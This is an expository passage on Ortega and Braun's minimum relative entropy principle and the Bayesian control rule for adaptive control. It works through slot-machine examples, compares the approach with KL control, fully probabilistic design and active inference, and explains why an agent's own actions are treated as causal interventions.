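# Minimum relative entropy and causal interventions in adaptive control

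## The problem of acting in an unknown environment

Adaptive control is the problem of acting well in an environment whose behaviour is unknown in advance. An engineer who has a map of a maze can program a robot's route before it goes in. Without the map, the robot has to find the walls by driving around, which takes time it could have spent getting out. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, give two more examples: aiming a cannon without the right measuring equipment, and designing an autonomous robot to explore Mars.

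Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, then in Cambridge University's engineering department, proposed using information theory to derive an agent that can act in an unknown environment. The designer starts with a specialist agent for each possible environment, then finds the single agent that deviates least, on average, from the right specialist, with deviation measured in bits. Their solution, the Bayesian control rule, depends on treating the agent's own past actions as causal interventions (values set from outside) rather than as evidence.

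### Actions, observations and histories

In the model, an agent and an environment take turns. At turn $t$ the agent issues an action $a_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{O}$. Any rewards are part of the observation. The sequence $a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots$ is called the history.

Two families of probabilities govern that record. The agent's policy, $P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, o_{<t})$, gives the probability of the next action after everything that came before (the subscript $<t$ stands for all turns before $t$). The environment has its own law, $Q(o_t \mid a_{\leq t}, o_{<t})$, for the next observation, which may depend on the action just taken as well as on the past. Multiplying the two, turn by turn, fixes the probability of any history of length $T$:

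$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, o_{<t})\; Q(o_t \mid a_{\leq t}, o_{<t}).$$

An agent plays a slot machine with two levers. The left lever pays out with probability 3/4 and the right with probability 1/4. The agent chooses a lever each turn by tossing a fair coin. The history "left, win, right, loss" then has probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 9/64, or about 14%.

The same product can be regrouped into a policy part (1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4) and an environment part (3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16). Ortega and Braun (2013) group it this way in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, as do Veness, Hutter and colleagues (2025) in *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*. The notation in the second paper, from Google DeepMind, shows that the environment part takes the actions as given. If someone replaces the machine while the agent keeps tossing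 its coin, only the environment part changes.

An agent also predicts what it will observe, and these predictions may be wrong. Ortega and Braun therefore describe the agent and the environment each as a probability distribution over whole sequences of actions and observations. The probabilities of the symbols (actions or observations) that a system produces are a "propensity", the law by which it generates them, while the probabilities of the symbols it receives are a "plausibility", the degree to which it expects them. Actions are thus random variables, as observations are. Standard decision theory usually treats only observations as random variables and the action as something the decision maker simply picks.

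### Tailored agents and the adaptive control problem

Ortega and Braun call an environment *known* when the agent's predictions match the environment's actual probabilities after every possible history. The designer can then build in a policy that makes the resulting histories desirable, which makes the agent *tailored* to the environment. They deliberately leave "desirable" open, so it can mean maximizing expected utility or staying close enough to a prescribed path. If the aim is money, the agent tailored to the slot machine above pulls the left lever every time.

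Now suppose that a second machine has the levers swapped, so that the right one pays 3/4 of the time, and that the agent does not know which machine it faces. In general, there is a countable set of possible environments $Q_m$, indexed by $m$. One of them is drawn with prior probability $P(m)$ before the interaction starts. For each $Q_m$, the designer already has a tailored agent $P_m$. The adaptive control problem is to construct one agent $P$ that behaves as much like $P_m$ as possible, whichever $m$ was drawn.

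When a tailored agent serves as a component of the adaptive agent, Ortega and Braun call it an *operation mode*. Each mode combines a hypothesis about the environment with the policy that suits it. In the slot-machine problem, there are two modes: mode 1 pairs "left pays 3/4, right pays 1/4" with "always pull left", and mode 2 pairs the reverse hypothesis with "always pull right".

This formulation makes two strong assumptions, that the true environment is in the set and that the designer has already solved every environment in it. Ortega and Braun concede that computing the optimal policy for even one hypothesis is intractable in many cases. The advantage is that each specialist already determines how to act in its own environment, so the adaptive agent only has to work out which specialist to resemble. For that it needs a way to revise its beliefs about $m$, and the designer needs a measure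 of "close".

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the revised belief in a hypothesis after an observation $o$:

$$P(m \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{m'} P(o \mid m')\,P(m')}.$$

The prior $P(m)$ is the belief before the observation, the likelihood $P(o \mid m)$ is the probability of the observation if $m$ is true, and the posterior is the revised belief. The denominator makes the posteriors of all hypotheses sum to one. Revising a belief this way, using a value that came from outside the agent, is called *conditioning*.

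Let the agent begin with probability 1/2 on each machine. It pulls the left lever and wins. A win on the left has probability 3/4 on the first machine and 1/4 on the second, so the posterior for the first machine is

$$\frac{3/4 \times 1/2}{3/4 \times 1/2 + 1/4 \times 1/2} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

A second win on the left lever raises the probability of the first machine to 9/10, and a loss there on the third pull lowers it back to 3/4. The arithmetic is easier in odds. Each win on the left multiplies the odds in favour of the first machine by three, and each loss divides them by three. On the right lever, a win divides the odds by three and a loss multiplies them by three.

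The agent can also use the posterior to make predictions. After the first win, it assigns probability 3/4 to the first machine and 1/4 to the second, so its probability that the left lever pays again is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625. This weighted average over hypotheses is called a Bayesian mixture. If the first machine is the real one, the true probability is 0.75, and the agent's prediction approaches it as evidence comes in.

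### Relative entropy

The measure of closeness comes from data compression. A good code gives short codewords to likely symbols, and the ideal length for a symbol to which the coder assigns probability $q$ is $-\log_2 q$ bits. If the symbols really follow a distribution $p$ and the coder has built the code for $q$, the messages come out longer than they need to be. Relative entropy, also called KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), is the average excess per symbol:

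$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability 3/4 and a predictor gives it 1/2. The code for a fair coin spends exactly one bit on every toss. The best code for the real coin would spend 0.81 bits on average over a long run, and the difference is the relative entropy:

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\frac{3/4}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/2} \approx 0.439 - 0.250 = 0.189.$$

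The wrong prediction increases the loss by about 0.19 bits per toss, or about 189 bits over a thousand tosses. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The order of the distributions matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Predicting 3/4 for a fair coin, for example, increases the loss by 0.21 bits per toss. If the predictor gives probability zero to something that can happen, the relative entropy is infinite.

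The formula applies to actions as well as observations. On the first slot machine, the tailored agent always pulls left, so an adaptive agent that pulls left with probability 3/4 deviates from it by $\log_2(4/3)$, about 0.42 bits a turn. The formula also applies to whole histories, because taking logarithms turns a product of probabilities into a sum of code lengths. The 9/64 history above takes 2.83 bits, of which 2 bits encode the coin-tossing agent's choice of levers and 0.83 bits encode the machine's payouts. A designer can therefore use bits to score both how well an agent predicts and how well it acts.

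### Exploration, exploitation and the Bayes-optimal ideal

Adaptive control usually aims for high expected utility rather than low relative entropy. The difficulty is balancing exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best given current knowledge, with exploration, which means taking an action for what it may reveal.

A small example shows the tension between earning reward now and gathering information for later. An agent knows that one lever pays 1 with probability 0.6. A second lever pays 1 either always or never, with equal prior probability. If only one pull remains, the first lever is better, with an expected payout of 0.6 against 0.5. With two pulls left, using the first lever twice earns 1.2 on average. Trying the second lever first earns 0.5 on average and reveals whether it always pays. The agent can then choose the lever with the higher expected payout, either 1 or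 0.6, which averages 0.8 and brings the total to 1.3. With ten pulls left, the comparison is 7.7 against 6. The second lever's expected payout on the first pull is 0.5 in every case, but trying it becomes more worthwhile when the agent has more pulls left in which to use what it learns.

An agent that makes this calculation over its whole future is practising Bayes-optimal control. It chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes expected utility under the prior,

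$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_m P(m)\, \mathbf{E}[U \mid m, \pi],$$

where a policy covers every possible history and so already includes the response to whatever the agent might learn. Ortega and Braun describe the construction in two steps: average the candidate environments into one mixture environment, then find the best policy for the mixture as if it were a known one. No separate rule for exploring is needed. As *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) points out, such an agent never labels an action as exploring or exploiting; the labels are an observer's gloss. The idea is old. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, traces it to work on "dual control" that began with Feldbaum in 1961. The survey also notes that a Bayes-optimal policy will in general earn less than the best policy for the true environment, because it may have to spend actions on finding out where it is.

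This is hard to compute because the value of an action depends on what the agent will know later, which depends on the actions and observations in between. A direct search therefore has to follow every possible history. Ortega and Braun put the amount of computation on the order of $|\mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{O}|^T$, the number of action-observation pairs raised to the power of the horizon $T$. With two levers and two outcomes, there are four pairs, which give about a million histories for ten turns and about a trillion for twenty. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same growth rate in a small worked example, with $4^d$ states of knowledge at depth $d$.

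Planning in a known environment can take far less computation. The standard case is a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the current state and the next state depends only on that state and the action, so the agent can ignore how it got there. With $K$ states, $K$ actions and $K$ turns, planning takes on the order of $K^4$ steps, according to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026). The history matters again when part of the situation is hidden, and an unknown environment amounts to a hidden state that never changes.

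The exponential figure applies to brute-force computation, though, and some problems can be solved with less. On a slot machine the order of the pulls doesn't matter, so the agent needs only the number of wins and losses on each lever. With two levers and fifty turns, there are roughly $10^{30}$ possible histories but only 23,426 different tallies. For bandit problems (the general name for slot-machine problems of this kind) with many levers, even the tallies become too numerous. A theorem that Gittins published in 1979 helps if rewards are discounted by a fixed factor per turn, because the agent can then compute an index for each lever separately and pull the lever with the highest index. These shortcuts depend on special structure, and Ortega and Braun repeat the common view that finding the optimal adaptive agent is generally intractable even for toy problems.

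In *VariBASed*, de Vries, He and colleagues (2026) still call the exact computation "hopelessly intractable". They approximate it with neural networks and sampled look-ahead, and test the method on a function-optimization task and a grid world. *EUBRL* (2025) describes a cruder shortcut, which is to plan as though the agent's current belief would never change. Used alone, this shortcut ignores what the agent could learn by pulling the doubtful lever, which was the reason to pull it.

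Ortega and Braun also object that the ideal requires the designer to settle on a unique optimal policy before the first interaction, and so to put a lot of work into a model and a prior that no evidence yet supports. This seems the weaker of their two objections, because many planners in the 2016 survey alternate between planning and acting, and so plan only for the situations that actually arise, though they still rely on the prior.

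### What an agent's own actions tell it

Bayes-optimal control doesn't have to settle how to treat actions as evidence, because the agent follows the same policy whichever environment is the true one. The policy part of a history's probability is therefore the same under every hypothesis and cancels out of Bayes' rule. With operation modes it doesn't cancel, because each hypothesis has its own policy. For example, suppose mode 1 pulls left and mode 2 pulls right, and an agent uncertain between them pulls left. Before the agent sees whether the machine pays, its history already contains an action that mode 1 would have taken and mode 2 would not. The agent updates its beliefs on observations by Bayes' rule, and the problem is how its own past actions should enter those beliefs.

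## Minimum relative entropy as a principle for prediction and action

Ortega and Braun build their agent by extending a result about prediction. In the prediction problem, nobody acts. A source emits symbols from one of several distributions $P_m$, each with prior probability $P(m)$, and the predictor must choose a single distribution $R$ before it knows which source it faces. Its expected loss, in bits, is the relative entropy averaged over the sources:

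$$\sum_m P(m)\, D(P_m \,\|\, R).$$

### Why the best predictor is a Bayesian mixture

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\sum_m P(m)\sum_x P_m(x)\log_2 P_m(x) \;-\; \sum_m P(m)\sum_x P_m(x)\log_2 R(x).$$

The first part doesn't contain $R$. It is the same constant for every predictor, so it has no bearing on which predictor is best. In the second part, $\log_2 R(x)$ is the same for every source. Summing over the sources first therefore gives

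$$-\sum_x \bar P(x)\log_2 R(x), \qquad \text{where } \bar P(x) = \sum_m P(m)P_m(x).$$

This quantity is a cross-entropy, the average code length when the symbols follow $\bar P$ but the code is built for $R$. It equals the entropy of $\bar P$, which doesn't depend on $R$, plus $D(\bar P\,\|\,R)$, which is zero only when $R=\bar P$. The best predictor is therefore the Bayesian mixture $\bar P$.

Suppose one source emits heads with probability 0.9, another with probability 0.5, and both are equally likely to be the real one. The mixture predicts heads with probability 0.7, and its relative entropy from the real source averages 0.147 bits. For a predictor that always gives heads probability 0.9, the relative entropy is zero if the first source is real and 0.74 bits if the second is, an average of 0.37 bits.

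The same argument covers later symbols. After a history $x_{<t}$, each source enters the average with weight $P(m)P_m(x_{<t})$. By Bayes' rule, this weight is the posterior $P(m\mid x_{<t})$ times a factor that all the sources share. The best prediction is then

$$R(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = \sum_m P(m\mid x_{<t})\,P_m(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The minimization problem can be solved separately for each history. Ortega and Braun credit the result to earlier work by Haussler and Opper, and see it as a "teleological" justification of Bayes' rule, because updating by that rule loses the fewest bits. This justification depends on the objective, which already averages over sources using the prior. A designer who wanted to limit the loss on the worst source would generally need different weights.

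### The best predictor as the best compressor

Relative entropy measures excess code length, so coding theorists face the same problem when they compress data from an unknown source. They solve it with a code that adapts as the data arrive, and the mixture gives such a code. The mixture assigns any sequence at least $P(m)$ times the probability that source $m$ assigns to it. If $m$ is the true source, the mixture's codeword for the whole sequence is therefore at most $\log_2 (1/P(m))$ bits longer than the one built for $m$.

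With two equally likely sources, the predictor uses at most one extra bit in total, however long the sequence. If the true source had a prior probability of one in a thousand, it uses at most ten. A predictor that never updates, such as one that treats a biased coin as fair, keeps accumulating extra bits as the tosses continue.

Ortega and Braun apply this reading to agents. Every interaction changes an agent's state, for example by writing to its memory, drawing on its random number generator or moving its body. If an engineer encodes those changes as binary strings, the agent's probability distribution determines how short the strings can be. Their example is a machine built to explore nature, which may store natural images using very little memory but artificial ones inefficiently. On this view, the best adaptive agent needs the fewest bits on average to encode its state changes, and compression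 alone can serve as a design principle.

For actions, the code runs in reverse. A decoder can turn random bits into actions, using three bits for an action of probability 1/8. An agent whose distribution is close to the right specialist's can therefore produce the specialist's actions from few bits. Measuring both actions and observations in bits makes it possible to add the two losses, but it doesn't explain why a designer should value a bit saved on actions exactly as much as a bit saved on predictions.

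### The naive mixture agent

To extend the objective, Ortega and Braun let the tailored agents $P_m$ play the part of the sources. The symbols are now actions and observations in alternation, and $R$ is the adaptive agent under construction. Its total expected relative entropy is

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,\sum_m P(m)\,\bigl[A_m(t)+O_m(t)\bigr].$$

Here $A_m(t)$ is the relative entropy between the action probabilities of specialist $m$ and those of $R$ at turn $t$, averaged over the preceding histories, and $O_m(t)$ is the same quantity for observations. No term is negative, so the running total never decreases, and the limit is the total over all turns.

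As mathematics this is the prediction problem again, and the derivation goes through unchanged. The solution for actions is

$$R(a_t\mid a_{<t},o_{<t}) = \sum_m P(m\mid a_{<t},o_{<t})\,P_m(a_t\mid a_{<t},o_{<t}),$$

with a matching formula for observations, in which the weights also take account of the action just issued. The result is the naive mixture agent. To act, it can draw an operation mode at random according to the current weights and issue an action from that mode's policy.

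Each mode's weight is proportional to its prior times the probability it assigns to the whole history, including the agent's own actions. This is a problem because the weights then change whenever the agent acts, before the environment has responded.

In the example with two slot machines, an agent that initially gives both modes equal weight might draw mode 1 and pull left. Mode 2 always pulls right, so its weight drops to zero and mode 1's rises to one. The agent is now certain that the left lever is the good one, before it has seen any payout. Later losses cannot change this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. The agent settles permanently on the wrong lever half the time, so on average it wins half its pulls, the same as if it tossed a coin every turn. The correct specialist wins three quarters.

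Yet this agent is optimal by the objective above, with a total loss of exactly one bit, because the average runs over histories generated by the specialists. When the left lever is the good one, the specialist pulls left on the first turn. The agent gave that action probability 1/2, which accounts for the one bit, and from then on it matches the specialist perfectly. Histories in which the agent itself pulls right have probability zero under that specialist, so they don't contribute to the loss. The objective measures how well the agent would predict a specialist it was watching, whose actions would be evidence about the environment.

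An agent that acts for itself has no specialist to watch. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) argues that an agent's own actions can't carry the kind of information that observations from the environment do, and that inference from them makes no sense. Its corrected objective treats past actions as interventions, so only observations change the weights.

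### Which distribution the designer varies

Several other theories of control also minimize relative entropy and are easily confused with this one. They differ in which distribution the designer is free to choose and whether it is the first or second argument of $D(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ generates the symbols and $q$ is used to encode them. Ortega and Braun use the specialists as $p$ and vary the agent as $q$.

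Reversing the order gives a different problem, which is to minimize $\sum_m P(m)D(R\,\|\,P_m)$. The same kind of rearrangement turns this sum into a constant plus $D(R\,\|\,G)$, where

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_m P_m(x)^{P(m)}$$

is the geometric mean of the sources, and $Z$ makes its probabilities sum to one. For the two sources used earlier, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the odds on heads are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean of the odds is 3 to 1, so $G$ is (0.75, 0.25). The table gives the average loss in bits for both candidates.

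| Distribution chosen | Loss in the second slot | Loss in the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, (0.70, 0.30) | **0.147** | 0.170 |
| Geometric mean, (0.75, 0.25) | 0.156 | **0.161** |

These differences are small, but they become extreme when some probabilities are zero. If one specialist always pulls left and another always pulls right, putting the agent in the second slot gives an even mixture, with a loss of one bit. In the first slot, every choice of agent has infinite loss, because any agent must sometimes do what one of the specialists never does. An adaptive agent built from specialists like these therefore needs the second slot, at least if it averages over them in this way.

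Ortega and Braun use both orders in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*. For control, they vary the first argument. A decision maker starts from an initial policy $P_i$ and picks a new one that trades off expected utility against the relative entropy from $P_i$, weighted by a constant $\alpha$. The solution is proportional to $P_i(x)\exp(U(x)/\alpha)$. It selects the action with the highest utility when $\alpha$ is very small and stays at the initial policy when $\alpha$ is very large. For estimation, they vary the second argument. They list adaptive control as another application of this estimation principle, so their adaptive agent in effect estimates the right way to behave.

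### KL control and fully probabilistic design

KL control, which Emanuel Todorov introduced and Bert Kappen and others developed, starts from how a system behaves without control. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, write $q$ for this free behaviour, $p$ for the behaviour under control and $R(x)$ for the cost of visiting state $x$. The controller minimises the expected state costs plus the relative entropy $D(p\,\|\,q)$, which penalises departures from the free behaviour. The optimal controlled behaviour is the free behaviour multiplied by $\exp(-\text{cost})$ and rescaled to sum to one. For example, if a particle drifts left or right with equal probability and going right costs $\ln 3$ more than going left, the optimal controller sends it left with probability $3/4$.

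Here the controlled behaviour is the first argument of the relative entropy, so zeros in the reference usefully exclude controllers that rely on physically impossible transitions. The free dynamics give such transitions probability zero, and any controller that used them would have infinite relative entropy. The optimal control is generally random. In one example, the controller must move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions, and it moves the first block left or right with equal probability.

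This formulation turns planning into probabilistic inference, but the computation can still be demanding. Even stacking four blocks on six positions within eleven steps required about 15 gigabytes of memory with the exact method, so Kappen and colleagues used approximations for larger problems. Their version of KL control also assumes that the dynamics and costs are known, whereas an adaptive agent has to learn which system it is controlling.

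Fully probabilistic design, a framework due to the control theorist Miroslav Kárný, also makes the controlled behaviour the first argument of the relative entropy. Kungurtsev and Russo (2026), in *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design*, formulate it as choosing the policy that minimizes $D(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ describes the joint behaviour of agent and environment and $q$ is an ideal for that behaviour. *Similarity-based transfer learning of decision policies* (2020) describes how the ideal replaces a reward function, with one factor for how the system should evolve and another for which actions the designer prefers. *Sensitivity and safety of fully probabilistic control* (2019) uses the factor for actions to impose constraints on the controller, and the survey *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) treats the ideal as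 expressing preferences about both performance and safety.

The designer can vary only the policy part of $p$, because the environment's response to each action is given. An action that seems good now may leave the system in a state from which it can't follow the ideal, so the optimal policy has to account for later turns. Kungurtsev and Russo give the standard solution, which starts at the last turn and works backwards. At each turn, it multiplies the ideal policy by a factor that decreases as the divergence expected after the action increases.

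Ortega and Braun's objective needs no such backward pass because the specialists are in the first argument of the relative entropy, so the probabilities of the histories in the average don't depend on the agent being designed. The agent's action probabilities on one turn don't affect how later histories are weighted, so each turn can be solved separately and the solution is easy to write down. This also means that the objective doesn't reward an action for what it will reveal, whereas Bayes-optimal control assigns such an action its full future value.

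### Action and perception as one minimization

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes perception and action as two ways of bringing an organism's model and its sensory inputs into agreement. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega, Friston and colleagues, 2020) develops a related framework for artificial agents. The agent minimizes $D(p\,\|\,\tau)$, where the first argument, $p$, is again the actual distribution, here the joint distribution of inputs and latent variables (quantities such as beliefs or model parameters that the agent doesn't observe directly), and $\tau$ is a target. The agent changes its beliefs through perception and its future inputs through action.

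The target serves both as a model of the world and as a statement of preferences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it is proportional to the exponential of the reward. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains that the framework can be used for control because future inputs depend on what the agent does, while for inputs already received, only the beliefs can change. If the target also links inputs to latent variables, the objective contains a term for the information that inputs provide about those variables. Minimizing this objective gives the agent a reason to explore, which Ortega and Braun's objective doesn't.

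Hafner and colleagues offer the framework as a way of classifying known methods and report no experiments. They also concede that relative entropy can trivially describe any system that has settled down, if one takes whatever the system does as the target. The claim that a system minimizes a divergence therefore has very little content until someone specifies the target. This is also true of Ortega and Braun's approach, where the choice of specialists and prior determines nearly everything about the resulting agent.

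### Why relative entropy

A designer could measure deviation in other ways, but John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to derive the right measure from consistency requirements. They considered someone who has a prior distribution, learns the averages of some quantities, and must pick a new distribution that fits those averages. Their axioms require, for example, that the answer be unique and not depend on the coordinates used to describe the problem. They concluded that the only acceptable method is to minimize relative entropy from the prior (they called it cross-entropy), which reduces to maximizing Shannon's entropy when the prior is uniform.

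This uniqueness claim has not held up in its original form. Jos Uffink showed that the axioms permit a broad family of entropies, including the Rényi and Tsallis entropies, as the review *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) recounts. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023) traces the original conclusion to an assumption that Shore and Johnson made inadvertently when they applied their third axiom. Even a repaired theorem would be of limited help to Ortega and Braun, whose adaptive agent's objective concerns how to encode symbols from an unknown source. Shore and Johnson vary the first argument of relative entropy, and their axioms concern how to revise a distribution under new constraints.

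A more practical reason to use relative entropy is that the relative entropy of a whole history is the sum of the expected relative entropies of its turns. Both Ortega and Braun's separation into turns and the backward pass of fully probabilistic design rely on this. To handle heavy-tailed distributions, Kungurtsev and Russo replaced relative entropy with Tsallis divergence, a one-parameter family that includes relative entropy as a special case. The sum then has an extra product term, and their method must repeat the whole backward pass until the policies stop changing.

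### Closeness to a specialist and utility

None of this shows that an agent should stay close to the specialists when the designer wants utility. Suppose that a specialist never opens a certain valve and the adaptive agent opens it once in a thousand turns. The divergence is about 0.0014 bits per turn whether opening the valve wastes a dollar's worth of water or floods a factory at a cost of a million dollars, but the expected loss is a tenth of a cent per turn in the first case and a thousand dollars per turn in the second. Conversely, if two levers yield the same utility and the specialist always pulls the left one, an agent that always pulls the right one has infinite divergence but loses no utility.

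A small divergence gives some protection when the stakes are limited. By Pinsker's inequality, the difference in expected utility between two distributions over outcomes is at most the range of possible utilities times $\sqrt{D\ln 2/2}$, with $D$ in bits. For the valve, this bound is about 2% of the range, while the actual loss is 0.1% of the range. If the range is a million dollars, the bound still allows a loss of about \$20,000.

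The choice of specialists can hide a worse problem. Imagine a doctor who must treat a patient at once for one of two equally likely diseases, with these utilities:

| Treatment | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 100 | −1000 |
| Drug B | −1000 | 100 |
| Drug C | 80 | 80 |

The specialist for disease 1 always gives drug A, and the specialist for disease 2 always gives drug B. Neither needs drug C, since each already knows the disease. The mixture that minimizes expected relative entropy gives A or B with equal probability, for an expected utility of −450. Always giving C would yield 80, but its divergence from both specialists is infinite. The specialists' policies show which drug is best for each disease but not how much worse the others are, which the doctor needs to know to see that C is the sensible choice.

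It doesn't help much to make the specialists less rigid. Let each one choose a drug with probability proportional to $\exp(U/10)$, as in the solution for control with a price on information. The specialist for disease 1 now gives A with probability 0.88 and C with probability 0.12, and B practically never. Their arithmetic mean still gives A or B 88% of the time, with an expected utility of about −387. Their geometric mean gives C almost always, because a geometric mean of exponentials is the exponential of the average utility:

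$$\prod_m \exp\!\left(\frac{U_m(x)}{\alpha}\right)^{P(m)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_m P(m)U_m(x)\right).$$

For specialists of this kind, averaging preserves the stakes in the first slot but loses them in the second. This argument covers only a single decision, with no chance to learn, and it requires utilities that are comparable across environments, which Ortega and Braun's more general notion of desirable behaviour doesn't assume. Still, it suggests that the case for averaging in the second slot is much stronger for predictions, where the aim is to be close to the true probabilities, than for actions.

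Ortega and Braun state that minimizing expected relative entropy is a different problem from maximizing expected utility, and they leave open whether their rule is a new criterion of optimality or a heuristic approximation to the old one. The heuristic reading seems easier to defend. If observations eventually lead the agent to the right specialist, its actions become as useful as that specialist's, and the doctor's dilemma disappears once the disease is known. The objection then applies to what the agent does before that point, and it is most serious when later learning can't repair an early mistake.

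## Why an agent's own action is treated as an intervention

The naive mixture agent fails because it treats its own action as if a specialist had chosen it. Ortega and Braun borrow their solution from the study of causation, which distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. For example, a thermometer reading of 35 degrees is evidence of a hot day, but not if someone has just held a lighter under the bulb.

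### Replacing one factor of the model

The chain rule of probability splits a joint distribution into one factor per variable, and for prediction any order of the variables will do. A causal model commits to one order. Each variable comes after the ones it depends on, and its factor describes the mechanism that produces it from them:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

An *intervention* that sets $X_k$ to the value $v$ replaces the factor for $X_k$ with a point mass, which gives probability one to $v$ and zero to everything else. The other factors stay as they are:

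$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid do(X_k=v))=\delta(x_k=v)\prod_{i\neq k} P(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

Ortega and Braun write a hat over the symbol, $\hat{x}_k$, where most of the literature writes $do$.

Conditioning on $X_k=v$ keeps the factor $P(v\mid x_{<k})$, so it raises the probability of earlier values that made $v$ likely. An intervention removes that factor, so the earlier variables keep their original probabilities. Later variables depend on $v$ in the same way in both cases.

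In the problem with two slot machines, the causal order is machine, lever, payout, and the factors are $P(m)$, $P(a\mid m)$ and $P(o\mid m,a)$. When the agent pulls the left lever, the intervention replaces $P(a\mid m)$ with a point mass on "left" under both modes. The weights of the two modes therefore stay at 1/2 each until the payout, so the agent can still recover from a bad first pull.

### A simulated data point

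Ortega and Braun explain why an agent needs this operation by imagining a statistician who fits a Bayesian model to a series $X_1, X_2, X_3$. She observes $x_1$, updates her beliefs about a parameter $\theta$, and then simulates the next value by drawing $x_2$ from her own predictions. She would never update on $x_2$, because it came from her beliefs, not from the source.

For example, let the source be a coin that lands heads with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, with equal prior probability. One observed head raises the probability of the 3/4 coin to 3/4. The statistician's model now predicts heads with probability 0.625. If her simulation produces a head and she updates on it, the probability of the 3/4 coin rises to 9/10, although the real coin has been tossed only once. If she fed a thousand simulated tosses back into the model, she would become practically certain of one coin or the other.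 She would settle on the 1/4 coin one time in four, whichever coin the source really had.

She can't leave $x_2$ out of her records, because Ortega and Braun then have the source wait for the simulated value before it produces $x_3$, which depends on $x_2$. Suppose that the source tosses its coin again and reports only whether the result matches the value she handed in. If she hands in heads and the reply is "match", she has to remember that she handed in heads to interpret it, since the same reply to tails would have meant that the coin landed tails. The simulated value therefore has to stay in the model as something the reply depends on, without counting as evidence in its own right.

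The posterior that does this is

$$p(\theta\mid x_1, do(x_2), x_3)\;\propto\; p(\theta)\,p(x_1\mid\theta)\,p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2,\theta).$$

Ordinary conditioning would include a further factor, $p(x_2\mid x_1,\theta)$. The odds in favor of the 3/4 coin are 9 to 1 (probability 0.90) without that factor and 27 to 1 (probability 0.96) with it. The intervention sets the factor to one, so the simulated value takes no bits to encode and carries no information.

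### The prize and the frog

The statistician's mistake only exaggerates a belief she had some reason to hold. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the same mistake turns complete ignorance into certainty. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert has been told where the prize is and always opens the right box. A designer models the expert's behaviour with three variables, in causal order: the location of the prize $\Theta$, the opened box $A$ and its content $O$.

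| Prize is in | Opened box | Content | Probability when the expert chooses | Probability under $do(A=1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 1 | Prize | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Box 1 | 2 | Frog | 0 | 0 |
| Box 2 | 1 | Frog | 0 | 1/2 |
| Box 2 | 2 | Prize | 1/2 | 0 |

This works well as a model of the expert. Anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can be sure that a prize will come out. Now an agent uses the model to choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is. The model gives each box probability 1/2, so the agent picks at random, and box 1 comes up. If the agent conditions on that choice, only the first row of the table survives. It becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, and it would have been equally certain of box 2 if that one had come up. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. With an intervention, the probability of a prize is

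$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(A=1))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,A=1)\,P(\theta)=1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12.$$

The delusion can cost the agent money. If the prize is worth \$100 and someone offers \$80 for the unopened box, the deluded agent turns the offer down, although the box is worth \$50 on average. If it then opens the box and finds a frog, its history has probability zero under its model, and Bayes' rule cannot correct the belief because it divides zero by zero. An agent that treated its choice as an intervention would conclude from the frog that the prize is in box 2.

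An agent that knows $\Theta$ can use either method, because the choice of box then tells it nothing more about the location. The problem also arises when the expert is fallible. If the expert picks the right box nine times in ten, conditioning on a random pick gives a probability of 0.9 that the prize is in that box, when the right answer is still 1/2.

### The same probabilities in a different causal order

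These calculations assume that the prize is placed before a box is chosen. Ortega and colleagues point out that the answer changes if the choice comes first. If an assistant waits until someone has picked a box at random and then puts the prize in it, the joint distribution is the same as when the expert chooses, so a record of opened boxes and their contents would look identical in the two cases. But the joint distribution now factors into $P(a)$ and $P(\theta\mid a)$. Setting $A=1$ replaces only $P(a)$, so the assistant still puts the prize in box 1. An agent that picks at random is therefore right to be certain of a prize.

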